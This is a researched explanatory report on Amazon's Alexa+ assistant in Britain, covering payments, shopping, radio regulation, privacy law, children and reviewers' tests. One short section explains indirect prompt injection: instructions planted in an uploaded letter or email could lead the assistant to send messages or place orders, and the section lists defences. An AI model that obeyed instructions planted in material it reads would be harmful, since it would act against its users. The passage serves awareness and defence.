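If Alexa+ hears "eight" as the number of people when the user meant the time, the user can ask it to change the party size, move the booking or cancel it. The booking service's terms apply, and may include a cancellation fee. Amazon does not explain on the page who would pay the fee if the mistake was Alexa's.

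According to Amazon's *About Food Ordering with Alexa+*, the user can add and remove dishes from a takeaway order until checkout, where a summary shows the delivery address and payment method. Alexa+ cannot cancel the order once it has gone through. The customer has to contact the delivery company quickly, since the restaurant may already be cooking.

Amazon applies the same rule to other purchases from outside companies. Amazon's *How Third-Party Services Work with Alexa+* tells customers with a question or problem to contact the company directly, using the details in the confirmation email or on the company's website. That email goes to the address on the Amazon account, so a family member who orders through a shared Echo may not receive it.

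### Who takes the payment

Many restaurant bookings need no payment in advance. For services that require payment, Amazon's *Payments for Alexa+*, a guide for companies updated in August 2026, describes two ways to pay. The guide is not specific to the UK, and British services may not offer both.

In the first, the customer pays with a card saved with the outside company. They link their account with that company to Alexa+ once, usually on a phone. At checkout, Alexa+ receives only a short description of each saved card, such as the brand and last four digits, and asks the customer which to use. It passes the choice to the company, which has the full card number and charges the card.

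The second way to pay uses a card saved with Amazon. The first time, the customer scans a QR code or responds to a notification in the Alexa app to give the company's service access. Alexa+ then presents the default card on the Amazon account, and the company receives a code that authorises the charge. Customers do not have to create an account or read out a card number, but they can more easily charge the wrong card, for example if the default is a shared family card or a work card.

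In both cases, Amazon says it "does not initiate the charge and is not the merchant of record". The merchant of record, the business formally responsible for the sale, is the outside company. This can confuse customers who spoke only to Alexa and paid with a card stored by Amazon, particularly as Amazon Pay, its payment service, may process the transaction. A customer seeking a refund for a cold meal, for example, would still have to go to the company that sold it.

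Amazon's certification guidelines forbid these companies from hiding costs and require that customers always know what they are committing to. If something fails, the service must give the customer a clear next step. These rules are sensible, though Amazon writes them and decides whether a company has met them.

### Shopping on Amazon

When users ask Alexa+ for a product, it brings up "top results from Amazon.co.uk", according to Amazon's list of 30 things for British customers to try. Users can then narrow the search, ask what reviewers thought, or check details such as whether a speaker is waterproof. Gift orders also go through Amazon.co.uk.

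Amazon's launch material does not mention any other shop for these requests. So when Amazon says Alexa+ will suggest someone's preferred kitchen roll "at the best price", it probably means the best price on Amazon, which may be higher than the price at Tesco.

Alexa+ normally asks for confirmation before it orders something, but a customer can also tell it to buy a product as soon as its price falls to a target. The customer then approves the purchase in advance, perhaps weeks before it happens. They may have bought the item elsewhere by then, or Alexa+ may have misheard a target of £15 as £50. Checking the target price when setting up the order can prevent that mistake, which nobody may be there to stop later.

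American customers have had a more ambitious version, Alexa for Shopping, since 13 May 2026. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) reported that it was replacing Rufus, the assistant in Amazon's app and website, and that people could use it without Prime or an Echo. T3's *Alexa Plus is now your personal shopper on Amazon too* said it combines a customer's purchases and browsing with their conversations on Echo devices. Someone who has told their Echo about a new puppy might see dog beds when they next shop on Amazon. T3 described Alexa for Shopping as a service for US users, and Amazon gave no UK date at launch.

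### Advertising and the order of suggestions

The order of results matters more on a speaker than on a screen. A web page can show 20 sofas at once, but Alexa+ can read out only a few before the listener loses patience, so the company it mentions first has a large advantage.

Amazon has published little about how Alexa+ chooses which businesses to recommend. *About Local Booking with Alexa+* says the assistant searches for salons by location and customer reviews. Restaurant recommendations come from the linked booking service, so a restaurant that is not on OpenTable is at a disadvantage even if it is nearer and better. Alexa+ may offer that restaurant's contact details instead.

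Amazon also has a feature called Natural Discovery, which suggests an outside service when it seems relevant, even if the customer has never heard of it. In the US, for instance, when someone mentions a faulty washing machine, Alexa+ may offer to find a repairer through Thumbtack. Amazon tells companies that these suggestions depend on the customer's "context and intent", but its description for companies does not cover how Alexa+ would choose between rivals such as Treatwell and Fresha, or whether a company could pay to be suggested first.

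ContentGrip's *Amazon previews Alexa+ Agentic Ads as checkout moves into conversations*, from a marketing trade site, describes a planned type of advert that would let people complete a purchase without leaving the conversation. Early work focused on measuring success, including how many people finished the purchase. This is a thin source, and it does not show that Amazon plans to use the adverts in Britain. If they do arrive, users will need to be able to tell a paid suggestion from an ordinary one, so a voice assistant would have to say aloud that a product is sponsored, where a website can print a label.

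### News, and whether the BBC supplies it

Amazon named The Guardian, the Press Association, The Independent, Reach and Future as its British news sources at launch. The Press Association is a news agency, Reach owns the Mirror, the Express and many local papers, and Future publishes magazines and websites. Alexa+ can draw on their reports to answer questions about the day's news.

Future, which supplies content to Alexa+, owns T3 and TechRadar, and both have covered the assistant in the UK. This connection is no reason to distrust their reporting, and TechRadar's reporter had some doubts about the assistant's football chat.

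Amazon's announcement lists the BBC only among the radio broadcasters, not the news sources. Stuff wrote that news came from The Guardian, The Independent and the BBC, a mistake that may have arisen because the announcement puts the two lists next to each other in the same sentence. Engadget's *Alexa+ launches in the UK* gave The Guardian and Future as examples of news sources.

People can still hear the BBC's own journalists report the news through Alexa+ by asking for a BBC station when a bulletin is on. If they ask Alexa+ to explain the same story, it gives its own summary, and there is no sign that the BBC has agreed to supply articles for these summaries. Amazon's launch statement did not give the terms of its agreements with the five publishers, so it is unclear what Amazon pays them or how it may use their work.

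### Why the law now protects radio on voice assistants

The BBC's place on Amazon's radio list will soon have legal backing. Nearly nine in ten people in the UK listen to the radio each week, and more of them now listen over the internet. Listeners tune a kitchen radio to a station themselves, but when they make a request to an Echo, Amazon's software decides what to play. A company in that position could charge stations for access, put its own adverts before their programmes, or steer listeners towards its own music service.

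The *Media Act 2024* amended an older communications law to add rules for "radio selection services", which are online services that play internet radio in response to a spoken request. The rules apply only to services that the government designates. According to the UK government's *Consultation on the designation of radio selection services*, a service can be designated only if a "significant" number of people in the UK use it to listen to radio. The minister also needs a report from Ofcom before designating any service, and the Act requires a minister who departs from Ofcom's recommendations to publish the reasons.

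Ofcom and the government have taken more than two years to apply the rules.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Most of the new legal provisions take effect |
| May 2025 | Ofcom publishes its method for assessing services |
| 19 March 2026 | Ofcom recommends designating Alexa, Google Assistant and Apple's Siri |
| 15 July 2026 | The government announces that it plans to do so and opens an eight-week consultation |
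| September 2026 | Ofcom consults on a code of practice |
| November 2026 | RadioToday reports that the three assistants have been designated |
| April 2027 | Stations' new protections begin |

By coincidence, Ofcom published its recommendation on the day Alexa+ launched in Britain. The summary of Ofcom's *Designation of Radio Selection Services* (2025) named only "Amazon's Alexa". If the rules had covered only the original assistant, they would not have applied to customers Amazon moved to Alexa+. The government's July plan also named Alexa+, and RadioToday's *Alexa and Siri face new rules to protect UK radio* (2026) confirmed in November that the designation includes it, along with Google's Gemini.

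### What Amazon will have to do

From April 2027, Amazon will have to take reasonable steps to ensure that people who ask Alexa+ for an Ofcom-licensed station reliably get it, rather than a competing service. It will not be allowed to charge broadcasters for carrying their live streams. The rules will also stop it from placing most kinds of advert before or during a stream, according to PPC Land's *UK forces Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant to carry radio streams*. This restriction does not cover a station's own adverts, which are part of the programme.

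The rules cover BBC, commercial and community stations that also broadcast over the air. They apply to live radio, so they will not guarantee access to podcasts.

The main difficulty will be vague requests such as "play Heart", which could mean the British pop station or the American rock band. RadioToday's *Ofcom proposes smart speaker rules for radio* (2026) describes a draft code that would require an assistant to identify the right station even when the request is unclear, and would let it use the listener's location and earlier requests to do so.

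Alexa+ should be better at this than the original Alexa, but it also encourages requests that don't name a station or service. If someone asks for "something cheerful while I cook", Alexa+ could reasonably play a radio station, a Spotify playlist or Amazon Music. A duty to provide the station a listener asks for would not obviously help radio with such requests.

### What broadcasters and Amazon think of the rules

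Radiocentre, which represents commercial broadcasters, welcomed the government's July announcement as a major milestone and pointed out that it covered the assistants' "AI powered spin-offs". Commercial stations depend on advertising, and they would lose out if Amazon charged them for access or sold adverts around their programmes.

Amazon's view of the coming rules is harder to establish. Its launch statement promoted the 1,000 stations, including those of the BBC, Global, Bauer and News Broadcasting, without mentioning the rules. Amazon also encourages people to listen to radio on an Echo, for instance by suggesting they ask Alexa+ to identify the song a station is playing, but these promotions don't amount to support for regulation.

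If Amazon's figure is right, most listeners will notice little change in April 2027, because they can already get their station. Amazon currently carries those stations by choice and by agreement, but after April it will have to carry them for as long as Alexa remains designated. Amazon can ask the government to remove the designation, but so many people in the UK use Alexa that the company would struggle to argue that hardly anyone listens to the radio on it.

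## What Alexa+ records and remembers, and the UK rules that apply

When someone asks Alexa+ for a radio station, Amazon can keep the audio, a transcript and a record of what Alexa+ did. Over time, the assistant also stores facts about the household, such as who is vegetarian.

The British privacy pages cited here describe the original Alexa and date from before the launch. Amazon's US pages cover Alexa+ in more detail. The British service probably works much the same way, but the two countries have different privacy laws, so some settings may differ.

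### What an Echo hears and sends

According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices and Your Privacy*, an Echo doesn't store audio or send it to Amazon until it detects the wake word or someone presses the button that activates Alexa. A blue light then comes on and the Echo starts sending audio, including a fraction of a second from before the wake word.

Amazon's servers check for the wake word again with more powerful software. If they don't find it, Alexa ends the stream. This catches some mistakes, such as when someone on television says "Alex", but by then Amazon has already received a little of the conversation in the room. Users can play and delete these recordings in the Alexa app.

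Follow-Up Mode keeps an Echo listening briefly after each reply, which makes it harder to know what the device will record. In the US, Amazon turns the mode on when a customer joins Alexa+, according to the American version of its *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*. On some Echo Show models, people can also interrupt Alexa without the wake word when the camera detects them facing the screen. Amazon acknowledges that Alexa may mistake a remark to somebody else for a follow-up request. Someone who asks about the weather and then mentions a hospital appointment to their partner could send both to Amazon.

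According to the older British page, users have to turn on Follow-Up Mode themselves. It is unclear whether it is still off by default for Alexa+ in the UK. The setting is in the Alexa app, and the device lights up when it is sending audio.

### What Amazon keeps

Users can have Amazon delete their recordings after three or 18 months, or tell it not to save any. The British privacy page gives no time limit for users who choose none of these options. If users choose not to save recordings, Amazon deletes the audio once Alexa has handled the request but keeps the text for 30 days. In the US, the 30 days start from the last request in a "chat", Amazon's name for a group of related requests, so returning to the same subject can extend the period.

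Alexa+ can also remember preferences from conversation, such as a liking for Thai food, and use them later to recommend a restaurant. Users can dictate notes with a feature called Remember This. In its UK launch statement, Amazon gave the examples of a mother being vegetarian and a son refusing to eat broccoli, which are facts about people who may never have spoken to Alexa.

Deleting a conversation does not necessarily delete what Alexa+ learned from it. According to the US FAQs, Amazon may keep preferences, notes and other information the user provided, even after it has deleted the recording and the text. Amazon's UK help page *Manage Remember This with Alexa+* explains how to archive notes, one at a time or all at once, but not how to delete them.

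Amazon's *Review or Delete Attachments Uploaded to Alexa+* explains that British users can delete files they have uploaded. In the US, Amazon warns that after a file is deleted, it may still keep extracted text, descriptions of any pictures and summaries. If the same applies in Britain, a parent could delete a letter about a school trip while Amazon kept the child's name and the date of the trip.

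### What each privacy control does

At launch, Amazon pointed British customers to its Alexa Privacy dashboard, which brings most of the settings together. The table lists the controls described on Amazon's privacy page and in the British version of its *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*.

| Control | What it does | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone-off button | Cuts the power to that Echo's microphones | Typed requests, or recording by another Echo |
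| Deleting recordings | Removes the chosen audio and its text | Amazon keeping orders, reminders and other records of what Alexa did |
| Automatic deletion | Removes recordings after three or 18 months | Amazon using them before then |
| Not saving recordings | Removes the audio after each request | The Echo sending audio, or Amazon keeping the text for 30 days |
| Managing the use of recordings | Lets users refuse human review of their recordings | Alexa using the audio to answer requests |
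| Deleting smart home history | Removes records of how people used other companies' devices | Amazon keeping device names, or manufacturers keeping their own records |
| Advertising preferences | Tells outside companies not to target adverts with Alexa's advertising IDs | Those companies receiving the IDs for other purposes, such as detecting fraud |

Outside companies that provide Alexa Skills do not receive voice recordings, but they can receive the content of a request. Deleting the recording from Amazon does not delete the outside company's copy of that content.

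Amazon uses customers' requests to train its speech and language systems. Its staff also review what it calls an "extremely small sample", for instance to spot errors such as Alexa hearing "Boston" when the customer said "Austin". Neither British page gives figures for how many recordings they review.

The US pages describe a wider use of data for Alexa+. Amazon trains its models on customers' interactions in general, and reviewers may check whether an answer was accurate and suited the customer. The setting that limits this use refers only to voice recordings, so customers who opt out have no clear promise about typed questions or the text of spoken ones.

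Amazon may keep using systems it trained on a customer's data after deleting that data, according to the US version of its *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*. Deletion doesn't undo the training, because a trained model doesn't hold each request as a separate entry that an engineer could remove. Amazon also keeps a copy of the text when an American customer reports a fault, even if the customer later deletes the conversation.

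Users of the original Alexa could delete that day's recordings by saying "delete everything I said today". According to Amazon's US help page *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History*, spoken deletion does not work with Alexa+. If the UK service has the same limit, users have to delete recordings in the app or on the website.

### The setting Amazon withdrew in March 2025

Some American Echo owners once had a stronger option, Do Not Send Voice Recordings, which let the device process spoken commands itself. Jackson (2025), in *Do You Hear What I Hear?*, reported that Amazon had told the option's users by email that it would stop working on 28 March 2025.

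The setting's removal did not affect British users, who had never had it. The setting worked only on the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15, and only for people in the US whose devices were set to English, according to BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon*.

An article in The Independent criticised the change as an example of "platform capitalism", in which the companies that own a service and set its limits get most of the benefit. Amazon responded to such criticism by saying it was focusing on the controls that customers used most and that worked well with generative AI in its cloud. It pointed out that people could still choose not to save recordings.

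The Independent reported that only about 0.03% of users had turned the setting on. That is weak evidence that people didn't want it, since hardly any Echo owners could have used it. Amazon's technical reason is better, because the large models behind Alexa+ run in its data centres. But an Echo could still turn speech into text itself, probably less accurately, and send only the text, not the audio.

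### What UK data protection law requires

The main law on personal information is the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces it, published its final guidance on smart devices on 11 June 2026, nearly three months after Alexa+ arrived. The ICO's *Setting out our expectations for the smart device industry* (2026) says the guidance covers how companies ask for consent, explain what they do with data and let people exercise their rights. Smart speakers are among the products listed in the ICO's *About this guidance*. The guidance is for the whole industry and makes no finding about Alexa+.

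A company needs a lawful basis for each use of personal information. Amazon can easily justify processing a request to Alexa+ for a song, because it cannot provide the service otherwise. Using personal information for training is harder to justify on that basis, and Amazon's UK privacy page does not name the basis it relies on. If it relies on consent, users have to opt in. In the ICO's *How do we ensure our IoT products process information lawfully?*, the regulator rules out default settings and silence as forms of consent. Amazon could instead rely on its legitimate interests, which would not require an opt-in but would oblige it to weigh those interests against the customer's.

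Most smart devices also need a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks and how the company will reduce them, before the processing begins. The ICO's *How do we ensure accountability in IoT products?* gives the reason: these products handle details of people's homes, health, habits and relationships. Alexa+ fits that description because it remembers conversations and can look through camera footage. The ICO also tells companies to consider, before they release an update, whether it changes what people expect to happen to their data. Replacing the original Alexa with Alexa+ on an old Echo changes those expectations.

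The separate Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations apply when a company stores or reads information on a device. Unless an exemption applies, the company must explain the purpose and get consent. The law firm Browne Jacobson says this consent is additional to any the company needs under the UK GDPR. The consent requirement probably explains why British users can refuse the cookies Amazon uses to target adverts on Alexa. Users who refuse may still hear adverts, but not ones based on their interests.

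In an ICO survey published in June 2026, only one in seven people clearly understood how their smart devices collected, used and shared data. The consumer group Which? (2025) told the ICO that most of the smart products it had tested scored less than 50% for privacy. Neither result is specific to Alexa+. Amazon's own explanations could also be clearer, as one of its British pages says it deletes an unused voice ID after three years and the other says 18 months.

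### Voice ID, visual ID and shared homes

A voice ID is a model of how someone speaks, made from recordings of their voice. Amazon stores it on its servers and uses it to recognise who is talking, so that "play my favourite artist" can play something different for each member of a family. Voice ID doesn't work for people who choose not to save recordings.

A visual ID does the same with a face, using the camera on an Echo Show. According to the British pages, the images and the numbers describing the face stay on the device, and Amazon deletes the ID if the camera doesn't recognise the person for 18 months. The US FAQs, which cover Alexa+, do not repeat the promise that this data stays on the device, so it is unclear whether that promise still applies to the new service.

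Both features are optional, and Amazon asks for consent. Data that identifies someone by their voice or face has extra protection under the UK GDPR, and a company that relies on consent to use it needs a clear statement of agreement. But when visual ID is on, an Echo Show compares the face of anyone who comes into view with those of the people who have enrolled, including visitors who never agreed to it.

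Voice and visual ID also don't keep one person's information private from other users. Anyone who uses a device on the account can access notes in Remember This, according to Amazon's US page *About Remember This with Alexa+*. If the notes work the same way in the UK, they could reveal a planned proposal to a partner, or do more harm by revealing a pregnancy or a debt.

The account holder can also play the recordings on the account, sort them by voice ID and look through 30 days of smart home history. Drop In, a feature of the original Alexa, lets people with permission call another Echo, which answers automatically after a tone and shows a light. Family members with that permission can also see whether somebody has recently been near a device. These features are reassuring when an elderly parent lives alone, but a controlling partner could use them to monitor someone.

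British families can set up Alexa+ by upgrading each adult's account, or by registering all their devices to one account and creating a profile for each person. Alexa+ doesn't let people switch between accounts on the same Echo. Sharing one account is simpler, but it gives one person control of everybody's recordings.

The ICO had heard about this problem from the public. Participants in the research for its *IoT citizen jury report* found the privacy choices during set-up long and confusing, and made them on behalf of other people in the home. The ICO's *Consultation on draft guidance on consumer Internet of Things products and services* reports that some of the 13 organisations and individuals who responded complained that the draft said too little about shared devices.

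The ICO says more in its final guidance, but it often only asks companies to "consider" measures such as allowing several accounts on one product. It also says companies should explain to other account holders what the main account holder controls. Lewis Silkin's *ICO guidance on the Internet of Things* (2026) identifies a smart speaker in a shared flat as the guidance's weak point. One flatmate's agreement to Amazon's terms doesn't mean the others have agreed.

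Guests have the least control over recordings. They have no account, have probably not read Amazon's privacy page, and may not know what the blue light means. On the original Alexa, a guest could sometimes delete a recording by asking aloud. If Alexa+ doesn't allow that in the UK, the guest has to ask the host to delete it. The UK GDPR doesn't cover what people do purely within their own household, so a complaint about a recording would normally be against Amazon, not the host.

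### Children

The ICO's Children's code, which sets standards for online services, covers smart speakers made for the general public as well as those designed for children, because children are likely to use both. Amazon's UK launch statement opens with an example of such use, the writer's five-year-old son asking Alexa to play "Yellow Submarine".

Under the ICO's guidance, these products must start with high privacy settings and should collect only the information they need. A company that relies on consent must get a parent's authorisation for a child under 13. Companies that offer these products to children must also do an impact assessment. Browne Jacobson adds that targeted advertising should be off by default if children are likely to use the device.

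Amazon introduced its main UK safeguards for children in 2021 with the Echo Dot Kids, which used the original Alexa. They included parental controls, a filter for songs with explicit lyrics and a block on voice purchases. Parents also have to give permission before a child can use Skills made for children, and can set up a visual ID so that an Echo Show displays suitable content when it recognises the child.

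These protections can fail when a child uses a shared Echo. In the US, parents can create a voice ID for the child, but Amazon says that if Alexa doesn't recognise the voice, the child gets the ordinary assistant without parental controls. Turning on Amazon Kids for the whole device is safer, though adults then get the children's version too. Amazon's UK launch statement did not explain how Alexa+ would work with Amazon Kids.

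This matters more with Alexa+, which can discuss almost anything, than it did with the original Alexa, which gave scripted replies. Amazon has given no results showing how well its checks on the model's input and output work in conversations with children.

The Independent reported that the US Federal Trade Commission had fined Amazon $25 million for keeping children's voice recordings in breach of American law, after which Amazon overhauled Alexa's privacy settings. Amazon now says on its US pages that it keeps children's recordings so parents can review them, and that it also uses them to train its models. Parents can delete the recordings.

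### When an assistant reads other people's messages

An assistant that reads documents and can take actions has a security problem that the original Alexa largely avoided. The document goes into the same prompt as the user's request, so the model may follow instructions a stranger has written in it as if they came from the user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection and have demonstrated it on several AI assistants.

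The possible damage depends on what Alexa+ can access and do. In the US, it can read and send email from a linked account, and Amazon stores contacts and upcoming events from those messages. British users can upload documents and emails, order goods and control door locks. A misleading sentence in an uploaded letter would do little harm if Alexa+ could only summarise the letter, but it could do more if Alexa+ could also send a message or place an order in the same conversation.

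Developers can reduce the risk by checking outside text before the model sees it, limiting what the assistant can do after reading it, and asking the user to confirm important actions. Amazon already checks text and asks for confirmation before most purchases, but a filter can miss an unfamiliar trick, and a tired user may say yes without listening.

Customers can also require a spoken code for orders from Amazon, or turn off voice purchasing. Amazon warns that these settings may not apply when an outside company takes the payment directly. A spoken code offers limited protection within a household, since anyone nearby can hear it.

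### Whether the Online Safety Act applies

The Online Safety Act 2023, which was not written with voice assistants in mind, requires some online services to assess and reduce the risk that users will come across illegal material, or that children will come across harmful material. Ofcom explained in *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) that the Act covers services where users share content with each other, services that search more than one website or database, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot that does none of these things is outside the Act.

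Alexa+ is probably at least partly covered. It draws on several publishers and other sources to answer questions, which looks like search. Alexa also lets users send each other messages, so the rules on sharing content may apply too. But the legal definitions are technical, and Ofcom's explanation does not mention Alexa.

The gap became clear when people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of women and children without consent. CREATe, a university research centre, reports that in February 2026 Ofcom decided not to investigate xAI over the separate Grok app but continued investigating the social network X. The government then promised to close what it called a "legal loophole", according to Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms*.

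Parliament responded with the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reported that chatbots were "set to be" brought under the rules on illegal content. The change is not immediate because the Act mostly gives ministers a power to make regulations. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* says the government is expected to use this power, along with powers in the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, to amend the Online Safety Act. Until it does, chatbots not already covered by the Online Safety Act remain outside it.

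Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the Act creates an offence of making or supplying chatbots that generate certain prohibited content. But Figueiredo's *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal* (2026) reports that MPs rejected a proposal to criminalise the developers of harmful chatbots. Clyde & Co most likely meant narrower offences. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) lists new offences for tools that generate intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and a home assistant is neither kind of tool.

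Lauro Fava of the law firm Pinsent Masons doubted that extending the Act was a good idea. He said chatbots would probably need rules of their own, which would add to a law that was already too prescriptive. For Alexa+, new regulations would most affect conversations that involve neither a search nor another user, such as a child asking for a bedtime story or a teenager asking for advice.

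## How well Alexa+ works, according to tests and usage figures

By early December 2026, no British organisation appeared to have published a measured test of Alexa+. The evidence from British homes comes from individual reviewers, who chose their own requests and did not count the failures. American reviewers have had the assistant for longer, and one of them counted its failures, but he was using American services.

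### Alexa+ in a British home

Lizzie Wilmot got Alexa+ almost as soon as it reached Britain because she already owned one of the newer Echo Show models. In T3's *I’ve been using Alexa+ for two weeks*, she describes asking it whether sweet peas planted too early would grow leggy, and how to cheer up a partner whose football team, Tottenham, was facing relegation. Alexa+ gave detailed replies, whereas the original Alexa would have said it wasn't sure how to answer. Wilmot struggled to find a question that Alexa+ couldn't answer.

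She also used it to plan her sister's hen do. Alexa+ looked for highly rated caterers in Suffolk, checked whether they were free on a particular date and helped write an invitation. She found the screen useful for this because it could show suggestions as well as read them out.

Her main complaint was that Alexa+ could be "very annoying". It gave long answers when she wanted short ones, and she found its enthusiasm hard to take first thing in the morning. She asked it for shorter responses to certain questions and a calmer tone early in the day, and thought it improved as she adjusted it. Stuff's reviewer had also disliked its gushing manner at the London demonstrations.

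Wilmot's trial is good evidence of what Alexa+ is like to live with, but weaker evidence of its accuracy. She doesn't say whether she checked the gardening advice or whether the caterers really were available.

*Alexa+ promises an AI layer over everything*, a launch-day opinion piece by TechRadar's Graham Barlow, questions whether people want such an assistant at all. Barlow asked a relative about talking to the kitchen Echo as if it were a person, and the relative replied that they didn't even like talking to real people. He valued Alexa for timers, reminders, finding songs and hands-free cooking, which he described as things it does when he doesn't want to think. He saw little reason to rearrange his meetings aloud while his family ate breakfast, when he could do it silently on his phone.

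Barlow cites only one relative, which is too few to generalise from, and he had not yet used the British service day to day. But his point about privacy within the home applies however well the assistant works.

Other British coverage adds little about performance. GB News published Bushey's *We were one of the first to test Alexa+ in the UK* on the afternoon of the launch, too soon for extended use. Pratt's *The complete guide to Alexa and Alexa+*, published by Which?, updates an older guide to choosing an Echo. In November 2026, TechRadar published Watson's *The Alexa Tablet 12 Pro knocked the Kindle Fire-shaped chip*, a two-week test of Amazon's tablet. Watson praised the screen but was unsure who would want the tablet unless they "really like Amazon services".

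### Reviews from the rest of Europe

Other European reviewers were more critical. In Notebookcheck's June 2026 article *Alexa+, the Liar?*, Bernhard Rotter described asking for a vegetarian moussaka recipe with extra tomato sauce and a cheese crust. Alexa+ produced a suitable recipe but read the dash before each ingredient as a minus sign, as in "minus 500 grams of potatoes".

That mistake was harmless because it was obvious. Rotter then asked how deep Lake Neufeld in Austria is, and Alexa+ said only a few metres, when it is 24 metres deep. He suspected that the assistant had confused it with the much shallower Lake Neusiedl, and said he would probably not have noticed the error if he hadn't known that people dive there. When he repeated the question in the app to get a screenshot, he got the right answer every time.

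An assistant that always gives an answer, as Wilmot's did, will sometimes give a wrong one where the original Alexa would have said it didn't know. That risk may be worth taking for a question about sweet peas, but less so for one about medicine or the depth of a lake.

Rotter also lost a timer he had set while cooking. A few minutes after he set it, while he was talking to his parents, Alexa+ said something that nobody caught, and he later found the timer gone. He blamed Follow-Up Mode, which he said often led Alexa+ to mistake other people's conversation for a request. But that mode listens for only a few seconds after a reply, so Alexa+ may instead have misheard something as its wake word.

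In Italy, Moauro (2026) wrote in *Alexa+ alla prova* that speed was the assistant's remaining weak point. Martin Thalberg, a German user, switched Alexa+ off after a week because he thought Amazon had spoiled the things that used to work, as he wrote in mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026). He had used the original Alexa for years on several Echo devices to control lights, set timers and alarms, add to a shopping list and play the radio. He had found it useful, though its limited understanding often irritated him.

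Thalberg wrote in November 2026, six months after the German launch, so problems in the first few weeks don't explain his complaint. It also concerns the uses that matter most to many owners. Someone who mainly uses an Echo to set timers gains little from better conversation and notices at once if the timers become less reliable.

### What American reviewers found in 2025

Jason Del Rey, who had reported on the leaked Amazon papers, tried Alexa+ for a few weeks on an eight-inch Echo Show. In *Is a ‘pretty good’ Alexa+ good enough to pull off a comeback* (2025), he stressed that this was a first impression, not a formal review. He found the conversation mostly fluent, though Alexa+ sometimes mistook a normal pause for the end of his turn, so he had to say its name again.

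Alexa+ ordered an Uber and found the cheapest football tickets at a nearby stadium. But the ticket search took four minutes of talking, and he wondered whether his phone would have been quicker. Alexa+ could not book the sushi restaurant he wanted because the restaurant didn't use OpenTable. It also told him that Spotify was playing when it wasn't, and he gave up trying to fix that after about ten minutes in the Alexa app.

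Other early users had trouble with simple commands, and Tangermann collected several of their accounts in *Amazon’s New AI-Powered Alexa Is a Half-Working Mess*. Kevin Roose, co-host of the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, said in August 2025 that Alexa+ could no longer reliably set and cancel alarms. When he told it to cancel one, a command he thought he had given 1,000 times before, nothing happened.

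That autumn, Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, who reviews smart home products for The Verge, reported that many requests took up to 15 seconds and that even asking for the weather could take more than ten. She could lock doors and adjust the thermostat in ordinary language but could not get Alexa+ to control her bathroom fan properly. It also told her it couldn't make coffee, although she had connected it to a smart coffee machine.

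Daniel Wroclawski had a better experience, which he described in Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon’s Assistant Desperately Needed*. He got Alexa+ in October 2025 and used it with his family, mostly on a four-year-old Echo Show 15. The original Alexa had often failed to understand his five-year-old son, who pauses, repeats words and says "um", but Alexa+ understood him almost every time.

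Alexa+ also handled loose phrasing well. Wroclawski could ask for "the light over the sink" without remembering what he had named it, and when he said the bathroom was damp, Alexa+ turned on the extractor fan. The Verge's reviewer had failed with the same kind of appliance. The two homes probably had different fans, switches or settings, which is one reason owners can't judge from a single review how Alexa+ will work in their own home.

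Wroclawski also asked Alexa+ to turn on his garden lights if a camera detected movement in the middle of the night, and it created a routine that ran from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. He had been moving his smart home away from Alexa but stopped after the upgrade.

He still ran into faults. Alexa+ gave the wrong day for a snowstorm and did not recognise his motorised kitchen curtain for weeks. When he ordered an Uber, it got his home address and the destination wrong, although it gave the correct home address when he asked for it. At first it perfectly recalled his mother's apple pie recipe from a photo, but two weeks later it needed several prompts to find it.

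### David Pogue's 135 tasks

David Pogue, a longtime American technology writer, appears to be the only reviewer who counted how often Alexa+ succeeded. In the summer of 2026, months after the full US release, he gave it 135 tasks on a new 11-inch Echo Show lent by Amazon and filmed the session. He based many of the tasks on Amazon's own list of more than 50 things to try. He reported in *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment* that it got about half of the 135 tasks right.

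Alexa+ did well on one tester's general questions, such as which train would get him to New York by 11.30. It also handled his calendar without a mistake, including a request to move a board meeting from Tuesday to Friday.

Many of the failures involved services that Alexa+ should have handled well. It told him that a laptop on Amazon cost $639 while the screen showed $696. When he asked for birthday presents for a son who liked video games and football, it displayed gifts for women. It insisted that he needed a Ring subscription that he already had. When he asked for a plumber, it displayed four options for how urgent the job was. He chose "ASAP", which it apparently misheard as "Shaq", the nickname of a retired basketball player.

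Several of Amazon's suggestions didn't work. Pogue asked Alexa+ for a podcast four times, but it never produced one. It also told him it did not support creating songs, despite Amazon's partnership with Suno. It could read the temperature from his thermostats but not change it.

Pogue drew heavily on Amazon's more ambitious examples rather than testing a random sample of what people ask, so a household that mostly sets timers would probably see fewer failures. A random sample of the same size would have a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points on a result of about 50%. A single fault could also cause several failures. For instance, Pogue had trouble requesting songs because Alexa+ wrongly treated his Spotify account as a free one, and the trouble ended when he removed and re-added the account.

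The result is therefore a poor estimate of how often Alexa+ fails in daily life, but it is a fair warning about Amazon's advertising, because Amazon invites customers to try the suggestions on its list.

Amazon told Pogue that his account did not reflect most customers' experience. It also said it had begun fixing several of the bugs he reported and was investigating others.

### What changed between the reviews

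Three of the American reviewers tried some of the same tasks about six months apart.

| Task | Del Rey, July 2025 | Consumer Reports, late 2025 | Pogue, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering an Uber | Worked | Both addresses wrong | Worked |
| Booking a restaurant | Failed, as the restaurant was not on OpenTable | Worked | Not reported |
| Using the calendar | Not tried | Worked | Worked |
| Playing chosen music | Said Spotify was playing when it was not | Not reported | Failed until he relinked Spotify |
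| Controlling the home | Not reported | Mostly worked | Could not adjust the thermostats |

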